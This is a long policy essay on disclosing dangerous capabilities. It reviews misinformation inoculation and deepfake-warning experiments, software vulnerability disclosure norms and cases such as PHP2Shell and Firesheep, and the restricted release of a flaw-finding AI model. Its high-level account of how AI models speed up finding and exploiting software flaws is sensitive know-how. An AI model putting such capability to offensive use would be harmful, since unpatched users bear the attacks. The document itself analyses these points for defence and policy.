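On both platforms, the researchers asked people directly about a headline. People scrolling at home get no such question, so they have to remember the lesson unprompted. Psychologists call the difficulty of applying a lesson in a new setting the transfer problem. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested it with the same emotional-language video.

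Wang and colleagues had participants browse a simulated social media feed, liking and sharing posts as they normally would. Partway through, participants had to watch either the inoculation video or a control video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. Across four experiments with about 3,800 people, the inoculation reduced sharing of emotional posts in only one, where every manipulative post used the trick the video had just explained. The effect in that experiment was 0.16, close to the 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had found for sharing. The effect on sharing disappeared when Wang and colleagues mixed in invented posts that used other tricks, or filled the feed with real tweets.

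The two experiments with real tweets are hard to interpret, because an emotional tweet need not be manipulative and people may have been right to keep sharing it. The experiment with mixed tricks is stronger evidence against the lesson, because its posts were clearly manipulative and people still failed to apply what they had heard minutes before. They had heard it under good conditions, since they couldn't skip the video and its sound was on by default.

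Field data on sharing would be more conclusive, but they are hard to get. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, 2025) ran two preregistered campaigns on Twitter/X with a pool of 967,640 users. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links linked to unreliable sites in both the treated and control groups.

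This is weak evidence that the video failed, because few users in the treatment group saw it. For privacy reasons, Twitter/X showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and filled the rest of the audience with similar people. About a quarter of the targeted users then watched, so at most 7.5% of the sample received the treatment, and the researchers could not identify them. They could also get significant results in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, which is a good reason to distrust any field study that chose its time window after the fact.

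Even a perfect campaign might change sharing very little. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that it can only affect people who share misinformation by mistake, rather than from habit or political loyalty. Those people must also watch the video, meet a misleading post before the lesson fades, and be about to share it. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, with an effect size of 0.36, but were not significantly less willing to share it. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions that analysis's methods, so the exact figures may not hold.

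Sharing may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a person can stop believing false posts without changing what they share. But misinformation seems to change beliefs much more than actions. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) describe its effects on beliefs as typically very large but its average effects on intentions as small. A treatment that protects beliefs may therefore prevent less harm than its effect on beliefs implies.

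### How long a warning lasts

Warning people about a capability six months before attackers get it is of little use if they forget the warning in a week. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly inoculation wears off in five experiments with 11,759 people.

Researchers tested three ways of warning people about manipulation. A text about the scientific consensus on climate change protected readers against a misleading petition, with an effect of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. *Bad News*, a game in which players spread their own misinformation on a simulated social network, had an initial effect of 0.78, but after nine days it was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. The emotional-language video had a smaller initial effect, about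 0.30, but kept roughly 78% of it after 29 days. In their Twitter/X paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a trial by other researchers in which the effect of the same video decayed within 48 hours.

In the last experiment, Maertens and colleagues gave some participants a second video after nine days. It either reminded them how to spot manipulative language, reminded them that misinformation was a threat without repeating how to spot it, or repeated the original video. The table shows the effects on day 29, compared with people who had not been inoculated.

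| Second video on day 9 | Effect on day 29 (*d*) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Reminder of the threat | 0.26 |
| Repeat of the original | 0.25 |
| Reminder of how to spot the trick | 0.44 |

Maertens and colleagues attribute the result to memory. In their experiments, how well people remembered the lesson best predicted whether they still resisted manipulation. Motivation mattered less, and mostly because it helped them remember. The reminder of the threat improved neither memory nor motivation, so it did little for people who already knew that misinformation is dangerous but had forgotten what to look for.

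Memory can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the original video improved memory at least as much as the reminder of the trick did, but on day 29 it worked no better than the threat reminder. The ranking of the boosters is also descriptive, and the margins of error overlap. The safer conclusion is that one warning fades over weeks, and that anyone using a delay of several months to prepare the public would have to keep teaching throughout.

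### Discernment and distrust

A person can catch more false headlines by doubting everything. Suppose a reader sees 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and rejects 30 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones as false. After a warning, the reader rejects 49 of the false headlines. The reader may have become more discerning and still reject only 5 true headlines, or may have become more suspicious of everything and now reject 13.

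| Reader | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Difference | Chance that a "false" verdict is right, if 5% of headlines are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30 | 5 | 25 | 24% |
| More suspicious | 49 | 13 | 36 | 17% |
| More discerning | 49 | 5 | 44 | 34% |

The last column uses a formula from Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. If *h* is the share of false items that a person calls false, *f* the share of true items that they call false, and π the share of all items that are false, then the chance that something they call false really is false is

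hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

When most of what people see is true, even a small rise in *f*, the rate at which they judge true items to be false, makes them reject many more true items. Readers who become more suspicious catch more false headlines than before, but a larger share of the headlines they call false are true.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed from studies of radar operators, separates the two changes. It assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of falseness, and that the reader calls it false when the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the impressions from true and false headlines are. On the usual assumption that the impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, it equals

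d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The reader's d′ is about 1.1 before the warning. It is still about 1.1 for the suspicious reader, who has only lowered the threshold, but rises to about 1.6 for the discerning one.

Many inoculation studies instead used the simple difference between average ratings of true and false items. Higham and co-authors show that a change of threshold can look like better judgement on this measure. In the table, for example, the suspicious reader's difference rises from 25 to 36 with no real gain in discrimination.

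*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games with signal detection methods. It concluded that the games had made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) replied with a larger analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved this ability without making people generally more sceptical.

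The larger analysis is the better evidence, but all 33 experiments came from the research group that developed the treatments. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that pooling more of the group's studies would not remove a flaw they all shared. For example, the invented posts might contain clearer signs of manipulation than real ones do. Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more scepticism but no better discrimination.

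Other results suggest that the gain is real but limited. Biddlestone and co-authors tested videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three helped people detect manipulative content, but only the one on polarisation improved their ability to distinguish it from ordinary content. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy helped people judge false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but not true statements or false ones that supported climate action.

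Warnings risk making people too distrustful, and this risk is greater because people already lean towards distrust. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A warning that only makes people quicker to judge news false therefore worsens their more common mistake, which is disbelieving true news.

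### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Lewis and colleagues showed 1,093 people in the UK short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who saw four real clips and a deepfake were no more likely to notice something odd than people who saw only real ones (32.9% against 34.1%). The researchers warned another group that at least one of the five clips was fake and asked them to pick it out. Only 21.6% chose just the deepfake, about the same as if they had picked one clip at random. The rest labeled at least one real clip as fake. Nobody in the unwarned groups had to pick out deepfakes, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the warning caused. But it does show that telling people to look carefully is not enough for them to spot a good fake.

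Platforms could label deepfakes that viewers can't detect themselves, and laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on this kind of disclosure. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In the first two experiments (175 and 275 participants), a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third (223 participants), a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some viewers read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and some read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

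| Video and warning | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, generic warning | 82.1% | – |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Control video with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | – |

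The specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence, but much of it remained. Some viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said they knew the video was fake. In the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of these people still relied on the video to judge the person guilty.

The setting probably exaggerates this effect. The official and the influencer were fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which the person was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Outside the experiment, people usually know other things about a politician and can weigh them against the video.

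In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. A voiceover mentioning the witness's fraud convictions, meant to discredit her, lowered belief in the accusation but did not make the warning more effective. Even together, the warning and the voiceover only about halved the effect of an unlabelled video with a respectable witness.

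Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. If the politician was not driving, participants did not know who was, so they kept using the only answer they had. If this is right, people need to be told what did happen as well as that the video is fake, and a general warning given in advance cannot tell them what happened.

Two earlier experiments on AI-written text had similar results. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics. Some participants first read an explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. The explanation reduced their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make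 mistakes had no effect either. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the explanation eliminated it.

Labels have also done little against AI persuasion in other trials. Clark and Lewandowsky cite one where warnings did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of political messages tailored to the reader, and another where they did not change how far people followed a language model's moral advice. This is less surprising than the deepfake results, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, whereas a fake confession loses its value as evidence once people know where it came from.

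### The liar's dividend

Clark and Lewandowsky's results for real videos suggest that falsely calling genuine evidence a deepfake can help a guilty person escape blame, but not reliably. When the researchers wrongly flagged the official's real confession as a deepfake, the share of participants who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop was much smaller for the influencer, from 83.3% to 78.9%, and her average guilt rating did not fall significantly.

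These experiments test the liar's dividend only imperfectly, because the label seemed to come from the social media platform. Voters may be less likely to believe an accused politician who makes the same claim. But a politician has advantages the label lacked, such as loyal supporters and the chance to repeat the claim for weeks.

The generic warning may matter more for public demonstrations of AI. It lowered viewers' ratings of guilt for both the fake and the real confession, without making them more likely to think the video they saw was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against generic warnings. A developer that announces only that its model can make convincing videos of anyone is giving the public a generic warning, which will also help people who want to explain away genuine recordings.

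### What carries over to AI capabilities

These trials support demonstrating manipulation capabilities, provided that the developer explains them. An inoculation resembles a demonstration because it shows people how a trick works without giving them a tool for using it on others. Treatments that taught people what to look for worked best, while reminders of danger and general distrust of AI did little. A useful demonstration of AI voice cloning, for example, might show how a scammer would use a copied voice and what to do on receiving such a call. None of these trials tested practical advice such as hanging up and calling back on a known number, although it may be more useful than trying to hear whether a voice is fake.

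These experiments give much less support to the case for release, because no trial compared an explained example with free public use of the same capability. The game *Bad News* comes closest, since its players produce misinformation themselves, but they do so in a safe simulation with a built-in lesson. Its effect was strong at first and faded quickly. Two other results hint that exposure without explanation teaches people little. The Instagram users in the control group had presumably seen plenty of fearmongering before, yet most of them misidentified it. In Lewis and colleagues' deepfake experiment, people who used social media more were no better at finding the fake. Neither result is strong evidence, since the first rests on a single awkward question and the second on a correlation, but an advocate of release would have expected the opposite.

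Release could still prepare people in ways that these experiments would miss. Years of living with AI-made video might change habits, such as which sources people check before believing a clip, and a month-long study cannot detect that. Institutions that would ignore a demonstration may also respond to real incidents.

Nor do the trials bear on software flaws or pathogens, where awareness alone offers little protection.

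## What software flaw disclosure shows about publicity and repair

When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, users can do little except install an update once the maker has written one. Publicity therefore has to get the maker to act before it can help users. Security researchers have argued for more than thirty years about how much to publicize flaws, and have left an unusually long record of what happens when people disclose a danger or keep quiet about it.

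### How deadlines became the norm

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the software's maker or to the CERT Coordination Center, which the US government had funded after a worm spread across the early internet in 1988. Makers often ignored these reports, since a flaw the public didn't know about did them little harm. Frustrated researchers began to publish everything they found, sometimes including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. They called this full disclosure and argued that makers would fix flaws only if publicly embarrassed. Makers replied that publishing flaws helped criminals attack customers who didn't yet have a patch.

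Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. In 2000, CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers set the publication date, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

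By July 2025, software makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported with a 90-day deadline. One maker became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These figures have no comparison group, and makers may have improved for other reasons. Project Zero also understands that some makers handled its reports before other people's reports that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for other flaws that were just as serious.

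Project Zero has repeatedly changed how much it publishes and when. From January 2020, it waited the full 90 days by default before publishing a flaw's details, even if the patch came sooner, as Security Magazine reported. A year later, Willis (2021) announced that the team would instead withhold technical details for 30 days after a patch, provided the maker had met the deadline. In a 2025 trial, the team began naming the affected maker and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, while keeping the details private (Willis, 2025). The trial applied warned withholding to individual flaws. Project Zero considered this safe because all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that a particular program has one.

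### From report to repair

PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers patched two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without a password run code on a server. The Hacker News reported that both scored 9.2 on a ten-point severity scale, and that a site was at risk even if its own code was secure. The table gives a timeline of the disclosure, with dates mainly from *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026).

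| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reported the first flaw | PHP's security team |
| 24 August | Another firm, Wiz, sent its own report | – |
| 18 September | OpenAI independently reported the same root cause and more ways to attack it | – |
| Before the release | PHP's team gave the patch to distributors, who package PHP for users, on condition of secrecy | The distributors |
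| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws | Possibly attackers |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, PHP announced an early release, and Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake | The public, in outline |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | The distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix | Anyone able to compare it with the old version |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP released the patches, a day ahead of its original plan | Everyone |

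InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports the attempt that Amazon recorded. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said its team had found no working public exploit. Both accounts could be true, because the attempts may have failed or used an exploit that was kept private.

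Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that he shipped the fix early because attacks had begun. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the Foundation accused the company of breaking the embargo. The early release gave Chainguard's customers six hours of protection if attackers already had a working exploit, but if they didn't, it showed them where to look for the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for a patch.

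Moussouris compares this with an earlier case she helped coordinate. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The makers of the affected software prepared patches that did not make the flaw obvious, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. The details came out by accident 13 days after the patches. In the PHP2Shell case, news of the flaws leaked while the patch was still secret, so server operators could not install it.

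Adding parties to an embargo makes a leak more likely, and in this case AI made the leak more damaging. According to Lorenc, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Chainguard's team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris concludes. Lorenc was defending a disputed decision, so his account needs some caution. If it is accurate, though, the reasoning behind Project Zero's early announcements no longer holds for important software. An attacker who knew only which product was affected used to face months of searching, but one with a good model may now need a single night. That would make even a bare warning the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described.

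Secrecy had not helped PHP earlier either. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had found one of the two flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix. After Calif's report, the maintainers needed 71 days to produce one. Calif had also proved that attackers could exploit the flaws, so a convincing private demonstration may have prompted the repair that two years of internal knowledge had not.

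### Whether publicity speeds up repair

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the main claim of the full-disclosure movement in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, to model the chance that a software maker releases a patch on a given day if it has not yet done so. Disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half, after allowing for differences such as the severity of the flaw. For a maker with a steady 1% chance of finishing on any day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

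This is the best evidence in the software field that exposure causes repair. However, it does not come from a randomised experiment. People who publish flaws may choose ones that software makers can fix easily, or publish when they expect a patch soon, and either habit would exaggerate the effect. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many makers had no team for handling reports. A large company that now patches within weeks has less room to speed up.

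The study found that open-source developers patched faster than closed-source developers. Publicity may therefore matter less where outsiders can already read the code and see what remains unfixed. However, volunteers also run short of time, as PHP's maintainers did.

### Whether it speeds up attacks

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. It used alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks tended to spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks did not change.

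Full disclosure therefore seems to have led to earlier attacks rather than more of them. Earlier attacks are still harmful, because fewer computers have the patch installed when they happen. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a larger effect when researchers reported many flaws at once. Attackers may do best when defenders are busy, which is worrying now that AI tools find flaws faster than people can check them.

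Publishing a flaw can attract far more attackers, even when a patch is released with it. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) searched antivirus records from 11 million computers for files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether the same files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used as zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as such. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

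This does not contradict Mitra and Ransbotham, who compared two ways of publishing, whereas Bilge and Dumitraș compared the periods before and after publication. Their results partly support both sides of the old argument. Secrecy had left the targets of those 18 flaws undefended for most of a year, because the attackers knew about the flaws and the software makers didn't. But the attackers had mostly used the flaws against a few chosen victims, and publication put everyone without a patch at risk. The sample contains only flaws that attackers found first, so it can't show how often attackers find flaws before anyone else does.

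### How long a flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw private is most useful if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Two 2017 studies give very different estimates of how often someone does.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, uses a private group's data on more than 200 exploits it developed over 14 years. The flaws these exploits used remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, someone else found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws the group still held. Over 90 days, the figure was below 1%.

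In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among about 4,300 flaws in two browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study examined. RAND's group wanted exploits that would last, so it had good reason to favour flaws that other people were unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers pay for reports, which attracts many researchers who use similar tools on the same code. The studies also counted different events. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public, so it missed any that spy agencies or criminal groups kept secret. Herr and colleagues could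 count duplicate reports sent privately to the maker, but these tend to stop once there is a patch.

RAND's estimate makes it look fairly safe to withhold one obscure flaw for a few months, and Herr and colleagues' makes it look risky for popular software. The number of flaws matters too. Suppose that a developer withholds 20 flaws for a year, and that others find each one independently with probability r. The chance that they find at least one is

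1 − (1 − r)^20.

If a developer withholds 20 flaws and each is rediscovered independently, the chance that someone else finds at least one within a year is about 69% at RAND's annual rate of 5.7%, and about 96% at 15%, the bottom of Herr and colleagues' range. A developer whose model finds hundreds of flaws should therefore expect others to find some of them within months, even at RAND's lower rate.

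Both studies describe human researchers. AI models trained on similar data may search in similar ways, which would make them more likely to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. PHP2Shell fits that pattern, since OpenAI found the same root cause 38 days after Calif's first report. But Calif was working under a programme run by OpenAI, so the two discoveries may not have been fully independent.

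### A tool that anyone could use

Publishing an easy tool for exploiting a flaw gives attackers a working attack rather than just information. In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that made one such attack easy. Many websites at the time encrypted only the login page, then recognised each user by a small piece of data that the browser sent unencrypted. Someone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy that data and act as the user.

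Security specialists already knew about this attack. Robert Graham had demonstrated it at a conference in 2007, with tools that took some skill to use, and most large sites had carried on as before. Firesheep made the attack possible with a few clicks, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day. Facebook let users choose to encrypt their whole visit in January 2011, and Twitter did the same in March.

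The sequence suggests that release can work where demonstration has failed. The websites could already fix the flaw by encrypting every page, and Firesheep gave them a reason to do so even though it cost money and slowed their services a little.

Firesheep may not have been the only reason companies adopted encryption. Google had switched Gmail to full encryption by default in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep, and Facebook was dealing with the theft of users' passwords in Tunisia when it introduced its own option. Facebook's option protected only users who found the setting and turned it on, and the company did not finish making encryption the default until 2013. Meanwhile anyone could use Firesheep, and nobody knows how many accounts were taken over with it. The case is reasonable evidence for releasing an attack tool when a few companies can stop the attack but won't, though it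 gives little support for releasing one when nobody has a remedy.

### AI and the 90-day deadline

The 90-day norm was based on the assumption that a maker needed about three months to fix a flaw and that the flaw would usually stay secret that long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that attackers and researchers both work faster now. The team finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Language models also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so she recommends assuming that an exploit exists as soon as the patch does.

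Project Zero has therefore stopped giving makers an extra 30 days after a patch. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. This limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For most reports, the team will also stop granting grace periods and tying publication to whether the maker has fixed the flaw, because negotiating over each report takes too long.

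Anthropic is moving faster. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets it add 14 days if a maker is progressing. Both organisations already use a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are exploiting.

PHP2Shell shows how the shorter limits could make flaws public before they are patched. Calif's first report reached PHP on 11 August, and the patch came out 71 days later. A strict 60-day limit would have made the details public on 10 October, 11 days before the patch. A 30-day limit would have done so on 10 September, 41 days before the patch, and Anthropic's extension would have delayed that by only 14 days. Anthropic can allow longer for unusually complex repairs, and the maintainers might have worked faster under a deadline,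 but a deadline would not have given them more engineers to fix deep flaws in every supported version of PHP.

Makers raised this problem with Project Zero before it changed its policy. Some warned that companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. They also worried about having to fix flaws that had deadlines before more serious ones that had none. Silvanovich gives these concerns as reasons for shortening the deadline in stages. In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a maker can always patch faster by spending more, so the model doesn't cover a small volunteer team already working at capacity.

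Anthropic's own record also shows how hard it is to keep to a disclosure deadline. In November 2026, the company said that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier were still not public, although its policy called for disclosing them. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been right in those cases, but maintainers have less reason to meet a deadline when they have seen earlier ones pass without consequence.

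The two organisations disagree about what to do once a patch exists. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that this delay now creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can get the details from the patch. Her argument is strong for skilled attackers and for open-source software, where anyone can read the changed code. Anthropic's delay could still hold back people who would copy a published exploit but not develop one, though that group will shrink as capable models become easier to get.

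Project Zero used to defend publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that turning one of its reports into a real attack took a lot of skilled work, and that anyone able to do it could have found a similar flaw anyway. AI weakens that defence too. It makes secrecy less reliable and publication more dangerous, so the case for a shorter deadline depends on software makers also using AI to fix flaws faster. Anthropic offers some help with this, including suggested patches and free scans for important open-source projects.

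### After the patch

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Volker Dusch, a security engineer who worked on the PHP2Shell patches, explained to Barnes (2026) that browsers update themselves, but PHP updates usually pass through distributors and hosting companies (*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). InfoQ reports that when the patches came out, server operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked.

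Most organisations take much longer than a day to repair a flaw. The credit rating agency Moody's used scans of internet-facing systems to analyse more than 9,000 organisations that it rates. It found that the time to repair a flaw depended on what attackers were known to have done with it (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, 2026; DIGIT, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

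| Type of flaw | Median days to repair |
|---|---|
| No known exploitation | 107 |
| Known exploitation | 87 |
| Known use in ransomware attacks | 59 |

The first two rows draw on a public catalogue of exploited flaws that the US cybersecurity agency maintains. They suggest that news of real attacks makes organisations act sooner, but only by about 20 days. Even this may overstate publicity's effect, since exploited flaws tend to be more serious and security teams might have fixed them first anyway. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, seems to prompt a stronger response, and it is also the threat that managers can most easily imagine happening to them.

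The scans date from February 2026, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws, so organisations may since have become faster or fallen further behind. The Moody's data is consistent with a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems, according to *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026).

Attackers are quicker than the typical organisation. DIGIT cites figures from the security company Flashpoint in which the average time between disclosure and the first observed attack fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 days in 2025. Pogorelec (2026) uses data from another company, Rapid7, to report a shorter interval in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The figures need not conflict, because a few flaws first exploited months after disclosure can raise the average far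 above the typical time. Both companies sell security services and have some interest in alarming figures, but attackers are well ahead even on the slower estimate.

By contrast, makers can respond quickly once they know of an attack. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites research in which exploited flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after the attack was detected. The new disclosure deadlines therefore target the faster part of the process. Cutting a maker's time from 90 days to 30 can bring a repair forward by up to two months, but an organisation that takes three months to install it is still open to attack for three months after publication.

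Repair will get harder as the number of patches grows. Poireault notes that Microsoft had broken its own record for security updates three months in a row, and Microsoft (2026) told customers in May to expect more emergency updates. Moody's Ratings (2026) found that telecommunications and education were among the slower sectors to repair exploited flaws. More publicity will not help a school that has nobody free to install updates.

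### Who owns the remedy

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured how publicity affects software makers, who can fix a flaw and whose customers will blame them if they don't. Their result may not apply to people who can only install a patch, let alone to people facing a danger that can't be patched.

Even within computing, disclosure deadlines are sometimes extended when several parties must fix a flaw. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to address together. Silvanovich expects to make rare exceptions for hardware again. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards. Responsibility for fixing PHP2Shell was clear in one sense, but the PHP Foundation is asking companies that depend on the language to pay for more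 of its security work.

It can be much harder to decide who should respond to a general AI capability than who should fix a single software flaw. If a model finds a flaw in PHP, its developer knows whom to tell, but if it can find flaws in almost any software, the developer would have to notify thousands of software makers, and their repairs wouldn't stop the model from being used on other programs. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that nobody can patch voice imitation, but a bank can check unusual payments and a phone company can block some fake calls. An AI developer could give both of them private notice and a publication date, as Project Zero does with software makers. The developer would need to know what each could realistically finish by then, and missing the date wouldn't embarrass either of them much if the public thought someone else was responsible for the problem.

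## Claude Mythos Preview as a test of restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave some of the largest software makers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in almost any software, and withheld it from everyone else. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much access helped.

### What Anthropic did

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking. According to Mosk, its hacking skill came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work alone. A user gives it a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and writes a report with a working exploit.

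Mythos Preview did much better than other models in government tests. It solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On a US government test of writing exploits, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

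The model's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's maker Mozilla fixed 271, according to TechBriefly (2026). Some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching more code, or searching for longer, the second time.

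On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, could use the model to defend their own software and open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The stated aim was to give defenders "a head start".

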